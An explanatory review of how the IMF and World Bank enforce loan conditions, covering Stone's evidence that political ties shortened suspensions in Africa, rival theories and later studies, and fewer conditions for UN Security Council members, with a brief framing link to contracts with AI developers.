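# How the IMF and World Bank enforce loan conditions on strategically important borrowers, and what this suggests about AI developers

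## How conditional loans work and who decides when a condition is broken

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are lenders owned by their member governments. The United States, working with European countries, led their creation at the end of the Second World War. The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank finances development in low- and middle-income countries. Much of this money comes with conditions, a practice economists call conditionality. The borrowing government agrees to policies such as cutting a budget deficit or raising electricity prices, and the lender pays only if the government carries them out.

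The two institutions' major shareholders, the governments with the most votes, often want other things from a borrower too, such as military cooperation or a vote at the United Nations. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, recounts that the IMF suspended Pakistan's access to loans after its nuclear test in 1998 and restored it in 2001, when Pakistan agreed to cooperate with the US-led operation against the Taliban government of Afghanistan. In Stone's view, neither decision had anything to do with Pakistan's economic management, which remained poor. Stone offers this as an illustration and does not trace IMF lending in the years between. The war in Afghanistan would also have strained Pakistan's finances whether or not it cooperated. Even so, the episode suggests that political considerations can count against a borrower as well as in its favour. Stone makes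 a similar point about Turkey, whose access to IMF loans looked secure in the 1990s while it helped to contain Iraq, and looked doubtful once it refused to serve as a base for the 2003 invasion.

Such cases raise the question of whether the party entitled to punish a breach will do so when the punishment would hurt its own interests. Political scientists treat this as a commitment problem, because the lender gains from a reputation for strictness but may prefer to pay out the loan in the case at hand. The same problem can arise wherever one side of a bargain has the right to enforce it but needs the other side to stay in business or stay friendly. A current example is a government or company that has a contract with a frontier AI developer (one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) and would lose models it depends on if it enforced the terms. Lending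 is a good place to study the problem because the IMF and the World Bank have dealt with many borrowers under broadly common rules and have left decades of records.

### One loan, from the letter of intent to the last payment

Ghana's most recent IMF loan shows the ordinary procedure. The country's public debt and inflation surged from late 2021. In May 2023 the IMF approved a loan of $3 billion over three years under the Extended Credit Facility, its main longer-term loan program for poor countries.

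A conditional IMF loan starts with a letter of intent, in which the government sets out the policies it means to follow. Under the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality*, adopted in 2002 and still in force, the government prepares this letter with the help of IMF staff. It usually attaches a longer memorandum on its policies and a technical one that defines how staff will measure each target. The letter goes to the Managing Director, who heads the IMF, and then to the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments and approve each loan. In exceptional cases, a government may put sensitive promises in a side letter that is shown to the directors but not to the public.

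An IMF loan arrangement is legally a decision of the IMF's board, not an international agreement, and the IMF's guidelines tell drafters to avoid contractual language. The IMF's remedy for a broken condition is therefore to stop paying. If it chooses to pay anyway, nobody else enforces the condition.

Loan conditions come in several types, which differ in what happens when a government misses one. A prior action is a step the government must take before the board will approve the loan or a later payment. For example, Sri Lanka's government and IMF staff agreed on terms for the next payment in April 2026, but the Daily FT's *IMF completes EFF reviews, commends Sri Lanka, pushes reforms* (2026) reported that board approval still depended on energy prices that covered costs. The government restored those prices, and on 28 May the board released about 695 million dollars, according to Hiru News,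 a Sri Lankan outlet. Staff favour prior actions for governments with a weak record of keeping promises. However, the IMF's *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024) acknowledges that a government may take the step without believing in it, so that the effect is nominal or soon fades.

A performance criterion is usually a number that staff can check objectively, such as a minimum level of foreign currency reserves or a limit on government borrowing from the central bank. If the government misses the target, payment stops unless the board grants a waiver, which is a decision to pay anyway. Some targets adjust by a formula agreed in advance, for instance when foreign aid arrives late, so that the government doesn't miss them because of events outside its control and the board doesn't have to decide on a waiver.

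Reforms that are hard to express as a number, such as a new banking law or a better tax office, usually become structural benchmarks. Missing one does not by itself stop payment and needs no waiver. The board weighs the missed benchmark along with everything else when it judges whether the programme is on track. In the Sri Lankan case, 22 benchmarks had fallen due by the end of February, and Hiru News reported that the government had met most of them or carried them out late. The IMF still released the money. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) describes enforcement of benchmarks as laxer because somebody has to decide how much a late or half-finished reform matters.

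A missed performance criterion stops payment automatically, an unfinished prior action keeps the board from approving the payment, and a missed benchmark stops payment only if it is judged serious enough. Until 1 May 2009, the IMF could also make a reform a performance criterion, so failing to pass a law might halt a loan. Evidence on the 1990s therefore comes from a system that had more automatic stops, at least on paper, than the present one, which gives more discretion to whoever decides.

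After approval, the money comes in instalments, called tranches. Before each one, usually every six months, the board normally reviews whether the government has met the conditions and what it plans to do next. Staff first visit the country and negotiate an agreement with the government, and the board then decides on the basis of their report.

Ghana missed a target in its last review. At the end of December 2025, the Bank of Ghana's claims on the government and public bodies were slightly above their ceiling because of how the authorities shared the costs of a domestic gold-buying programme. The IMF board waived the breach in July 2026 and released the final 371 million dollars, according to Xinhua's *IMF board approves final 371-mln-USD disbursement for Ghana after economic reform review* (2026). The board's reasons were that the deviation was small and temporary and that the authorities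 had corrected it. This closely matches the IMF's rule, which allows a waiver only if the board is satisfied that the programme will succeed anyway, either because the miss was minor or temporary or because the government has taken corrective action. Nothing in the report suggests that any shareholder pressed for the waiver, which looks like a routine use of the procedure.

The rule is more flexible than Ghana's case makes it seem. According to the IMF guidance note, corrective action is the most common ground for a waiver, and the board has to judge whether the correction is good enough. Under the note, staff can also treat a miss as minor when they decide that the target is no longer critical, even if their only reason is that they set it badly in the first place, so a large miss can count as minor.

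Besides granting a waiver, the board can change the targets for later dates, combine two delayed reviews into one, as it did for Sri Lanka, or pay out less than planned and spread the rest over the remaining period. If the government and the IMF cannot agree on a way forward, no review takes place and the country cannot draw on its loan, which is what suspension means in practice. A loan like Ghana's ends automatically if 18 months pass without a completed review, though the board may allow up to three more months when a deal looks close. The government may also cancel the loan at any time without giving a reason.

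Suspension was common in the 1990s, the decade that much of the research covers. Stone cites a survey by IMF researchers who found that non-compliance interrupted 70 percent of that decade's IMF programmes at some point. The IMF therefore did not simply keep paying regardless of what borrowers did in that period. The figure does not show how hard it was for each borrower to get payments resumed.

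### How World Bank loans differ

The World Bank is best known for project loans, which pay for something specific, such as a road or a water system. The Bank releases the money as the work progresses. The conditions mostly concern the project itself, including how the government chooses contractors and treats workers and the environment.

A World Bank policy loan resembles an IMF loan in that the money goes into the government's general budget in return for reforms. But the IMF lends to help a country pay its foreign bills, and many of its conditions concern money, debt and reserves, whereas the Bank's policy loans tend to support longer-term reforms in areas such as energy, public administration or social spending. In the Bank's current form of policy lending, the government usually completes the required reforms, called prior actions, before the board approves the loan. The Bank then pays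 the whole sum at once, so it has no later tranche to withhold. Its leverage comes from what it asks for at the start and from whether it makes the next loan in the series. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Bank commonly paid out its structural adjustment loans in two or three tranches, so it had to decide, much like the IMF, whether a government had done enough to receive the next one.

### Staff, directors and capitals

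On paper, the IMF's highest authority is its Board of Governors, which has one governor for each of the 191 members, usually the finance minister or central bank governor. The governors meet about once a year and leave lending to the Executive Board. The Managing Director chairs that board, which has 25 directors and meets several times a week. The IMF says the board works largely from papers that management and staff prepare.

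This gives staff a good deal of power over what the directors get to decide. If a government has fallen far short of its commitments and shows little will to meet them, staff and management can decline to propose that the board complete the review. The directors may hear about it in an informal session, but they do not vote the borrower down, so the IMF often refuses a borrower without holding a formal board meeting on the review.

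Votes on the board depend on each country's financial stake, which roughly follows the size of its economy. The United States held 16.52 percent of IMF votes in 2020, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020), a guide by a group that monitors both institutions. Japan and China come next. At the main lending arm of the World Bank, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the shares on 16 April 2026 were as follows, from the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*:

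| Country | Share of votes (percent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 15.98 |
| Japan | 6.88 |
| China | 5.75 |
| Germany | 4.09 |
| France | 3.75 |
| United Kingdom | 3.75 |

The five shareholders that researchers most often study as a group are the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Together they hold just over a third of these votes. The US share is lower in the International Development Association, the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, at 9.56 percent.

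The United States can veto certain major IMF decisions, such as amending the charter, because they need 85 percent of the votes. Loans, reviews and waivers need only an ordinary majority, so the United States cannot block or force one through by its own vote. According to the Bretton Woods Project, directors typically decide by consensus rather than by formal vote, and the IMF does not generally publish their discussions, so outsiders seldom learn which director argued for what.

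If the United States or another major shareholder gets its way on a loan, it probably does so by persuasion, much of which can happen before the board meets. Directors answer to their governments, whose officials can also speak directly to IMF or World Bank management. By custom, Americans serve as president of the World Bank and second-in-command of the IMF. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), written for the US Congress, cites several studies suggesting that US allies tend to get more favourable IMF programmes. China holds far less than a majority of the World Bank's votes, but the paper also describes reports that Chinese officials blocked a Bank study recommending reform of China's state-owned companies, and pressed Bank officials to improve China's rating in a major publication.

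The economist Roland Vaubel argued in 1986 that the IMF has its own reasons to enforce conditions weakly, because lending justifies its budget and keeps its clients happy, while the rich governments that are its main shareholders would prefer strict enforcement. Stone points out that if IMF staff are the problem, enforcement should be strictest for important borrowers, because shareholders have most reason to watch those loans closely. If the shareholders themselves interfere, enforcement should be weakest for those borrowers. Tighter oversight of the IMF would address the first problem, while more independence for it would address the second.

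### Three points at which a lender can be lenient

Borrowers can get lenient treatment when staff and the government write the conditions, when the board judges a breach, or when the board decides whether to let a suspended borrower back in. Studies that look for favouritism at only one of these points can easily miss it at another.

A borrower that gets easy conditions at the outset may pass every review and never need a waiver. Researchers who study these initial conditions have mostly counted them, as Dreher and colleagues did for temporary members of the UN Security Council. They acknowledge that a count gives a trivial reform the same weight as a painful one.

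A lender can judge a breach leniently by granting a generous waiver or taking a forgiving view of missed benchmarks. IMF staff wrote in a 2005 review that waivers continued to serve "to provide policy space ex post", meaning that they gave governments leeway afterwards, especially over timing, that the original conditions had not. Some of this is plainly reasonable. A drought can wreck a budget, and staff are supposed to distinguish the effects of outside shocks from those of a government's failure to act. The number of waivers a country receives is therefore a poor measure of favouritism unless one also knows why it missed its targets.

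Stone argues that IMF enforcement varies mostly in how lending resumes after a suspension, because payment usually stops automatically when a government misses a performance criterion, without any discussion among the directors. Lending resumes only when the directors agree to it, and they may soften the terms. One government may have to meet its original targets in full, while another gets its money for merely improving its policies. Researchers can observe how long the suspension lasts. Stone describes Pakistan's return in 2001 as leniency of this kind. The earlier suspension followed a nuclear test, which does not break any economic condition of a loan.

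## Suspended IMF programmes in Africa, 1990 to 2000

The IMF may favour some borrowers mainly by resuming their loans sooner after a suspension. Stone attributes this to the incentives of the governments on its Executive Board. They want borrowers in general to believe that breaking a condition will cost them money, because a lender that always pays encourages governments to run their economies carelessly. But cutting off a particular government may destabilise an ally or alienate a moderate regime. A board member may also need that government's help at the time, for example in launching a peacekeeping mission in a neighbouring country.

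Stone had already turned this argument into a mathematical model for an earlier study of post-communist countries. In the model, a reputation for firmness is worth the same to the lender whichever borrower it punishes, but withholding money hurts the lender more when the borrower is more important. The lender therefore gives in sooner to important borrowers, who know this and so break their conditions more often. The model predicts that the IMF will suspend important borrowers' programmes more often than ordinary borrowers', but for shorter periods.

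### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a lender gains 10 units from holding out against a borrower that breaks its conditions, because other borrowers are watching. The lender loses 1 unit for each month it withholds money from an ordinary borrower, and 4 units for each month it withholds money from an important one. Since it won't lose more than it gains, it can credibly threaten to suspend lending to the ordinary borrower for up to 10 months, but to the important one for only 2.5.

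Suppose either borrower would gain 5 units by breaking a condition, perhaps by skipping an unpopular tax rise, and would lose 1 unit for each month without IMF money. The ordinary borrower would lose 10 units to gain 5, so it complies. The important borrower would lose only 2.5, so it breaks the condition and ends up 2.5 units ahead.

The lender never has to suspend the ordinary borrower, because the threat of suspension is enough to make it comply. It does suspend the important borrower, loses 10 units by doing so, and still doesn't get the tax rise. If the lender could commit in advance to suspending either borrower for ten months after a breach, both would comply and it would suspend neither. In Stone's full model, even the important borrower would be better off, because a credible threat would help it stick to stable policies. The example leaves out this benefit and fixes the gain from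 a breach at 5 units, whereas in the model the temptation changes over time. With the numbers above, a breach worth between 2.5 and 10 units tempts only the important borrower, and a breach worth more than 10 tempts both, so ordinary borrowers also break conditions, but less often.

The borrower's monthly loss can be larger than the missing loan. In *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis found that investors gave countries lower ratings after an interrupted programme, and that interest rates on emerging economies' bonds rose relative to safer debt. But a government that can get money elsewhere has less to lose. Cheeseman, Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry (2024) make this point about foreign aid in general in *Foreign aid withdrawals and suspensions*, and note that scholars have often seen China as a threat to aid conditions for this reason. The example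 doesn't allow for an unimportant borrower with a rich alternative patron, which might ignore a long suspension.

### Measuring suspensions and influence

Stone tested the argument on 53 African countries, month by month, from 1990 to 2000. Africa was a hard test because most of its governments had little international influence. Stone reasoned that if political ties affected IMF enforcement even there, famous cases such as Russia and Argentina were probably not exceptions.

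Stone used IMF payment data and other publications to infer whether each country's government could draw on IMF money in each month. These inferences could be wrong, because payments can stop for reasons other than a breach. *Unimplementable by design* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021), which infers interruptions from late reviews, mentions reasons such as administrative delays and changes of political leadership.

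Stone used a duration model, which estimates the chance that a suspension will end in a given month, given how long it has already lasted. Anything that raises this chance shortens suspensions. Stone used the same method for spells in good standing, which last until a government with access to IMF money loses it. The models take account of economic policy and domestic politics, including how democratic the country was, how soon it would hold an election, and how likely its government was to fall.

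Stone measured influence in three ways. The first was foreign aid, which indicated how much a donor valued a government. The second was membership of two groups with roots in colonial rule, the CFA franc zone and the Commonwealth. The CFA franc zone is a group of mostly former French colonies whose currencies France guarantees and which kept their foreign reserves at the French Treasury. The Commonwealth is a much looser association, mainly of former British colonies. The third was how closely a country's votes in the UN General Assembly matched those of the United States, France or Britain. Stone thought these votes mattered so little that governments could vote as they liked, which makes the votes a fair guide to their foreign policy.

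Stone also controlled for each country's IMF quota, its financial stake in the institution, as a guide to its size. Otherwise, American aid could appear to have an effect simply because big countries receive more aid and get more patience from the IMF.

### Which countries got back in sooner

The table shows that several of these ties were associated with much shorter suspensions. The last column gives what Stone could state with 95 percent confidence.

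| Tie | Best estimate of its effect on a suspension | With 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US aid, from the bottom to the top of the scale | Falls from almost 24 months to under 6 | At least 4.7 months shorter |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone | Almost 17 months shorter | At least 6 months shorter |
| Membership of the Commonwealth | A year shorter | Two weeks to two years shorter |
| Voting with France at the UN, from least to most | Given only as a minimum | More than 7 months shorter |
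| French aid, British aid or IMF quota | No significant effect | |

The estimate for American aid depends heavily on Egypt, which received roughly 2 billion dollars a year in the early 1990s, while the sample average was 32 million. The figure of under six months therefore describes Egypt, and Stone gives no estimate that excludes it. According to Stone, Egypt used its special role in Middle Eastern politics to win extraordinary debt relief and near immunity from IMF conditions in those years. For a more ordinary difference in aid (one standard deviation), suspensions changed by between less than one month and three and a half months. That is still a noticeable advantage for a government short of foreign currency, but it is much smaller than the eighteen-month difference between the two ends of the scale.

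The French and British results depend on membership and votes, not aid. According to Stone, Britain and France routinely helped members of their postcolonial groups, and France also rewarded governments that supported its foreign policy, because it had soldiers and businesses across the continent. The United States had fewer fixed commitments in Africa and helped whichever governments it valued, which were also the ones that received its aid.

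This explanation is plausible, but it is partly after the fact. Stone acknowledges that one might have expected French and British aid to matter in Africa, and it did not. Stone tested about a dozen measures of influence, including trade, and four had a statistically significant effect at the usual 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one such result in a dozen tests, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be an accident, though it is less certain exactly which ties mattered.

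### What starts a suspension and what ends it

Stone's main conclusion is that technical criteria decide when the IMF suspends a programme, while politics decides when the programme resumes. The IMF tended to suspend a country's programme when its central bank reserves fell sharply. A minimum level of reserves is among the most common performance criteria, so this is what one would expect if payments stop automatically after a missed target. But the fall in reserves did not help to predict how long the suspension lasted, and neither did inflation, the exchange rate or credit growth, whereas political ties did.

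The evidence for the technical half of this conclusion is fairly thin. The link between reserves and suspensions is statistically weak once the model includes political ties. Inflation and credit growth, which are central to most IMF programmes, predicted neither the start nor the end of a suspension in Africa, although other researchers had found that they mattered elsewhere. Stone also had only general economic statistics, not each programme's own targets. A government could exceed a borrowing limit or fail to pass a promised law, and later fix the problem, without either change showing up in these figures. A suspension that looks political might therefore have ended because the government had fixed the problem.

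Short-term government debt was the only economic measure that affected both stages. Governments with a lot of short-term debt kept their good standing for longer, but took longer to regain it once they lost it. Stone suggests that these governments take more care to avoid a suspension because they depend on investors' goodwill, and that investors make recovery harder once a suspension begins. In the invented example, these governments would lose more than 1 unit a month.

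The IMF also seems to have treated governments differently for reasons unrelated to their foreign allies. With other factors held constant, the programmes of far-right governments stayed suspended at least four months longer than those of far-left ones. Stone interprets this to mean that the IMF pushed right-wing governments harder because they were more willing to reform. If so, some of the variation in enforcement reflects how much reform the IMF thought it could get from each government.

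### Whether favoured borrowers broke conditions more often

Stone's model also predicts that borrowers who expect short suspensions will be suspended more often. The data on US aid fit this prediction. Stone estimates that a country without US aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when US aid was at its height.

The governments with the most American aid had shorter suspensions, but they also stayed on track for less time between them. This helps to rule out the possibility that the United States gave more aid to governments that were serious about reform, since those governments should have stayed on track for longer. Aid itself might instead make economic policy worse, as some economists have argued. Stone replies that this explanation must also account for why American aid had the effect while aid from France, Britain and other rich countries did not. The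 reply has some force, though the comparison again relies on Egypt.

For France, the evidence for this second prediction is weak, as Stone acknowledges. Countries with closer ties to France had shorter spells in good standing, and the best estimate of the difference associated with UN voting is more than a year. But the four measures of French ties are significant only at a lenient 15 percent level, even when taken together. Commonwealth members stayed in good standing slightly longer than other countries, the opposite of what the theory predicts, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

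Stone still uses these weak results to argue that favouritism is the more likely explanation for CFA members' short suspensions. The alternative is that members ran better policies, since they had accepted French control of their monetary policy. But better policies should also have kept them in good standing for longer, and there is no sign that they did. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from better policy.

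### Vaubel's alternative: staff who want to lend

None of this shows that a shareholder government asked the IMF for leniency. The leniency could still come from the IMF's own staff, as Vaubel argued. *The Causes and Consequences of IMF Conditionality*, by Dreher and Vaubel, sets out the theory in full. Under this theory, IMF officials can do little to raise their own salaries, so they try to increase the institution's budget, staff and freedom of decision. They like lending, and they also like imposing conditions, which gives them power over borrowers. But strict conditions drive borrowers away, so the staff tighten conditions only until the added power is no longer worth the lost lending.

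The theory has some support. Vaubel had earlier found that the IMF hurried to lend before the regular reviews at which members decide whether to increase its capital, which would help it argue that it needed more capital. Dreher and Vaubel also found that, between 1959 and 1999, the IMF set more conditions per programme after years in which it had lent out more of its resources, with a correlation of 0.71. This is consistent with an institution that can demand more when it already has plenty of borrowers. But both measures rose for long stretches of the period, and two rising series will correlate even if neither affects the other.

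*IMF Subsidies, Cancellations, and Resumptions* (Urbaczka and Vaubel, 2013) lists 41 programmes that the IMF cancelled over about two decades. Five were not followed by another programme. In 30 cases the government had a new loan within a year, including 21 within a day. Urbaczka and Vaubel conclude that the IMF rarely sustains its penalties because it is funded by the margin it earns from lending and has to cut staff when demand for loans falls sharply, as happened in 2007.

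Their list includes many cases that hardly look like penalties. Algeria's one-year loan ended in May 1995, four days early, and the IMF approved a three-year replacement the same day. Haiti's programme ended on exactly the day planned. An early replacement may hide a failed programme, but it may also be a routine change to a longer or larger loan, so Reinsberg and colleagues do not count a programme as interrupted if a new one soon replaces it. The list does show that powerful countries were not the only ones to get new loans quickly. Dominica got one on the day its old loan ended, and Benin got one a week after.

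Stone argues that the African results count against Vaubel's theory, which implies that enforcement should be strictest where shareholders have most at stake. Stone found it weakest for countries with ties to the United States, France or Britain. This is good evidence that the shareholders were not holding a lax staff to account, but it cannot show that the staff were strict. Stone compared borrowers with one another, so he could not have detected a general readiness to lend that shortened every suspension by the same proportion. The staff may have been too lenient with everyone, and the shareholders may have made them even more lenient with countries they had ties to.

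### Whether strictness brings governments down

Shareholders have a legitimate reason to go easy on fragile governments. Cutting off money usually makes an economic crisis worse, which might lead to a coup, and a coup would harm the country more than a missed budget target. Africa had 71 coup attempts in the years Stone studied, and 25 of them succeeded.

Stone found no evidence that coup attempts were less likely while a country was in good standing with the IMF. Poverty was the strongest predictor of coup attempts. Elected and other cabinet governments lasted at least four months longer with a programme in good standing, and the best estimate is more than a year. Stone doesn't accept this as an argument for leniency, because ordinary changes of government, unlike coups, tend not to damage an economy. But it does give a foreign government a reason to get IMF money restored to a cabinet it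 wants to keep in power.

Stone concludes that the evidence rejects the defence, which is a stronger claim than these tests support. The margin of error for coups is so wide that, by the figures in Stone's table, losing good standing could halve the risk of an attempt or double it. The comparison is also crude, because it groups countries whose programmes were suspended with countries that had no IMF programme. For cabinets, cause and effect probably run both ways. Stone found in the same study that governments at risk of falling took longer to get their programmes back on track, so a government's weakness may cause it to lose IMF money.

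A suspension can also backfire without removing anyone from power. Cheeseman and colleagues report that governments have presented aid suspensions as neocolonial interference to rally support at home, or have turned to non-democratic powers for replacement funding. Their review covers foreign aid in general, where donors often suspend payments over human rights or coups, so it applies to IMF loans only by analogy. A government that gains politically from a suspension would be hard to deter with a longer one.

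### Later research on interrupted programmes

Later studies with larger data sets do not straightforwardly confirm Stone. In *Unimplementable by design*, Reinsberg and colleagues studied 668 IMF programmes worldwide between 1980 and 2009. Breaches or stalled reviews interrupted 371 of them, and 241 never resumed. The study found no link between a programme ending for good and whether the country had a seat on the UN Security Council, how often it voted with the United States at the UN, or how much foreign aid it received. Their companion study of 763 programmes up to 2015 counted 512 interruptions of any length and again found no link with a Security Council seat or UN voting. The researchers suggest that politics may affect the design of programmes more than what happens afterwards.

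The second result is harder to reconcile with Stone's model, which predicts more interruptions for important borrowers. But the tests differ, because Reinsberg and colleagues counted aid from all donors, while Stone found an effect only for American aid. Voting with the United States had no clear effect in Stone's data either. The later models also hold constant the numbers of waivers and conditions, so they will miss any favour the IMF shows a government by waiving its breaches or setting it fewer conditions. Neither article measures how long suspensions lasted, which is where Stone found the strongest effects. In 2021 Reinsberg and colleagues still described research on how interrupted programmes resume as limited.

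The content of the programme did predict interruptions. In the larger data set, the estimated chance of an interruption rose from 40 percent for a programme with no binding structural reforms in its first year to 89 percent for one with 43, the highest number in the sample. Reinsberg and colleagues blame the way the IMF drafts its programmes. The department that deals with the country writes a first version, other departments add the reforms they care about, and officials avoid taking disagreements to senior management. One IMF official they interviewed said that a failed programme does little harm to staff members' reputations.

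On this account, many governments miss their conditions because no government could have met them all. But there is also a hint of Stone's pattern. The link between many conditions and failure disappeared for loans that the IMF approved unusually fast, which other research had treated as a sign that management considers the borrower important. It also disappeared in years when the G7 countries voted relatively alike at the UN. Reinsberg and colleagues think that in such cases the IMF's leadership and shareholders step in to rescue the programme, for instance with waivers. Both measures are indirect, and the second doesn't measure the importance of any particular borrower.

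A 2020 Boston University study, cited in the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office findings expose political pressures and over-optimism* (2025), found that countries with more IMF votes, or with closer trade or diplomatic ties to Western Europe, tended to face milder initial demands for budget cuts. In Stone's data, however, a larger IMF quota did not shorten suspensions. Voting power may therefore help a government negotiate its conditions but be of little use after it has broken them, although the two findings come from different periods and groups of countries.

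### The case for a more independent IMF

Stone proposes giving the shareholders less control over enforcement. Governments that might be tempted to cut interest rates before an election can leave the decision to central bank officials who don't face that temptation, and Stone thinks the IMF needs the same kind of independence. In the invented example, the shareholders lose 4 units for each month that money is withheld from the important borrower, because they value its friendship. An independent official who didn't share that concern might put the loss at 1 unit, and could then credibly threaten to withhold money from either borrower for ten months. Stone doesn't say which powers the Executive Board should give up.

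Vaubel's theory implies that independence would make matters worse, because officials who want to lend would have even fewer people checking on them. The comparison with a central bank is weakest here, since a central bank doesn't earn its budget by attracting borrowers. An independent lender might treat all borrowers equally and still enforce its conditions laxly.

Independent staff might also go on writing programmes that governments cannot carry out, and then punish those governments strictly for failing. Dreher and Vaubel cite historical work which found that the staff drove the growth of conditions over the decades, while the board tried to restrain it in 1968 and 1979. Reinsberg and colleagues recommend fewer and simpler conditions, along with more technical help. The temptation to favour friendly governments would remain, but there would be fewer breaches to forgive, and it seems sensible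 to do this before making enforcement stricter.

Stone also assumes that enforcing the conditions would help borrowers. The African study measures how strictly the IMF enforced its conditions, not whether countries did better when it was strict. Stone cites a contrary finding by the political scientist James Vreeland that IMF programmes reduced growth and shifted income away from the poor. Dreher and Vaubel found that programmes with more conditions did not significantly change any of the five measures of economic policy and performance they examined. If the conditions are poor, an ally in Washington who gets them relaxed may be helping the country.

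Making the IMF independent would also be difficult in practice, because the governments that would have to grant independence benefit from interfering and supply much of the IMF's money. They could promise to stay out of lending decisions and then break the promise when an important ally ran into trouble, which is the original commitment problem again. The IMF (2026) is reviewing how it designs programmes and sets conditions, for the first time since the pandemic. The announced themes include realistic economic adjustment, design under uncertainty and adequate financing, but not independence from shareholders.

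## IMF conditions for members of the UN Security Council

American aid and colonial ties tend to last for decades, so Stone's African results leave some doubt about whether these ties caused the IMF's leniency or something else about the countries did. A temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council offers a cleaner test because it makes a country more valuable to the IMF's major shareholders for only two years, while the country's economy and institutions stay much the same.

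The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China are permanent members, and each can veto a resolution. Ten other countries hold temporary seats. A resolution needs nine votes, so the permanent members cannot pass one alone, and they often want more than the minimum. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues) cites research which found that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A poor country with a temporary seat may care much more about its next IMF loan than about a dispute on another continent, so it and a permanent member could both gain from trading its vote for help with the loan.

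### How countries get a seat

Africa has three of the ten temporary seats. Asia, Latin America and the group of Western European and other states have two each, and Eastern Europe has one. According to Dreher and colleagues, the countries of a region usually agree on their candidates, and the UN General Assembly confirms them. About a fifth of elections are contested. A country cannot serve two terms in a row. African countries take turns more consistently than others, so the year one joins the Council should have little to do with its economy or its relations with Washington at the time.

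Council seats are not filled at random, however. Brazil and Japan win seats more often than their neighbours, and Eastern Europe follows no clear pattern. Oriola and Saadaoui (2026), in *Geopolitical Alignment and the Catalytic Effects of International Financial Institution Lending*, add that a government expecting a seat may start bargaining over its future votes before the election. Researchers can allow for lasting differences, such as Brazil's size, by comparing a country's loans while it is on the Council with its loans at other times. But this doesn't account for other changes that coincide with membership, such as when a new government seeks a seat and starts to reform the economy in the same year.

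Another problem is that only countries with loans have loan conditions. If a Council seat helps a country with fairly mild problems get a loan that the IMF would otherwise have refused, that loan may have few conditions simply because the country needs few reforms. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, warns of this kind of bias because research on IMF conditions often leaves out years when a country had no programme.

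### Fewer conditions, but in as many policy areas

Dreher and colleagues published the final version of the main study of the Council and IMF conditions in 2015. They used the IMF's records of up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. The records list a condition each time the IMF evaluates it, so the researchers divided the total number of entries by the length of the programme in quarters. They counted a country as a Council member from the year of its election, because governments often know the winner in advance.

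Council members averaged 6.6 conditions per quarter, compared with 8.3 for other borrowers. The gap remained when Dreher and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and allowed for differences in debt, trade, American aid and loan size. The mix of countries is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although programmes for the poorest countries averaged 6.6 conditions and other programmes 10.1. Their central estimate is that a seat reduces the number of conditions by about two and a half, or roughly 30 percent.

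However, only 18 of the 314 arrangements involved a Council member, and five of those 18 had more conditions than the average for other borrowers. Romania's 2004 programme had more than 12 conditions a quarter. The 2013 working paper gives a 95 percent confidence range of 33 to 39 percent, which is implausibly narrow for so few cases. That range matches a model with only a few control variables, while figures in the same table imply a range of about 13 to 38 percent for the model with the full set. Simpler regressions give estimates of a similar size, but most are significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

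The result is firmer for some kinds of condition and programme than for others:

| What the researchers counted | Result for Council members | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | Fewer | Holds in every model, sometimes only at the 10 percent level |
| Prior actions | Fewer | Holds in every model |
| Performance criteria | Fewer | Not significant with the full set of controls |
| Structural benchmarks | Fewer | Appears only in models that allow for recent elections |
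| Conditions in programmes for the poorest countries | Fewer | Holds in every model |
| Conditions in other programmes | Fewer | Significant only in the largest sample |
| Policy areas covered by all conditions | No robust difference | Slightly fewer, but usually not significant |
| Policy areas covered by performance criteria | About 20 percent fewer | Holds in every model |

Using the full set of controls cuts the sample from 314 arrangements to 217, because many countries lack the necessary statistics. Dreher and colleagues think the result for performance criteria weakens because of these lost cases, not because of the controls themselves. The estimate from the same simple model falls by half in the smaller sample, which supports their explanation. But it also means the result depends heavily on the third of arrangements with incomplete data.

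Security Council members had consistently fewer conditions than other borrowers on debt, foreign reserves, credit to the government and prices. The difference in reserve conditions matters for enforcement because a borrower with fewer reserve targets has fewer chances to trigger an automatic stop to payments from the IMF.

By contrast, Council members had more conditions on the public sector than other borrowers did. Dreher and colleagues suggest that governments may accept these conditions because they can more easily disguise a failure to comply. They cite a study that found that public wages rose as a share of government spending when democracies on the Council took part in IMF programmes, the opposite of the usual austerity. Counting conditions can't settle the matter, because a count ignores how demanding each one is. Three demands for reports would count for more than one demand to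 dismiss a tenth of the civil service.

### Kenya and Zimbabwe

Kenya won a Council seat in October 1996 and served for the next two years. It voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions. On the remaining one, about weapons inspections in Iraq, those three countries disagreed, and Kenya abstained with France.

Kenya's IMF programme at the time had two prior actions, thirteen performance criteria and nine structural benchmarks over three years. That is an average of two conditions a quarter, among the 20 lowest of the 314 arrangements. Kenya's programmes of 1993, 2000 and 2003, when it was not on the Council, had between 3.75 and 5.25 conditions a quarter.

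Kenya's Council seat may not explain these numbers. The IMF approved the programme in March 1996, seven months before Kenya was elected to the Council, so it had already set the two prior actions. The government may have known that its turn was coming, but Dreher and colleagues offer no direct evidence that the seat influenced the terms. In 1997, while Kenya was on the Council, the IMF suspended the loan over corruption. The seat therefore did not protect Kenya from losing the money, and the number of conditions may be low partly because some reviews never took place. The conditions covered 11 policy areas, slightly more than in the average programme.

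Kenya's voting record doesn't show much either, because the Council adopts many resolutions unanimously. In about half of the yearly records in Dreher and colleagues' data on Council votes, the member never voted against the United States.

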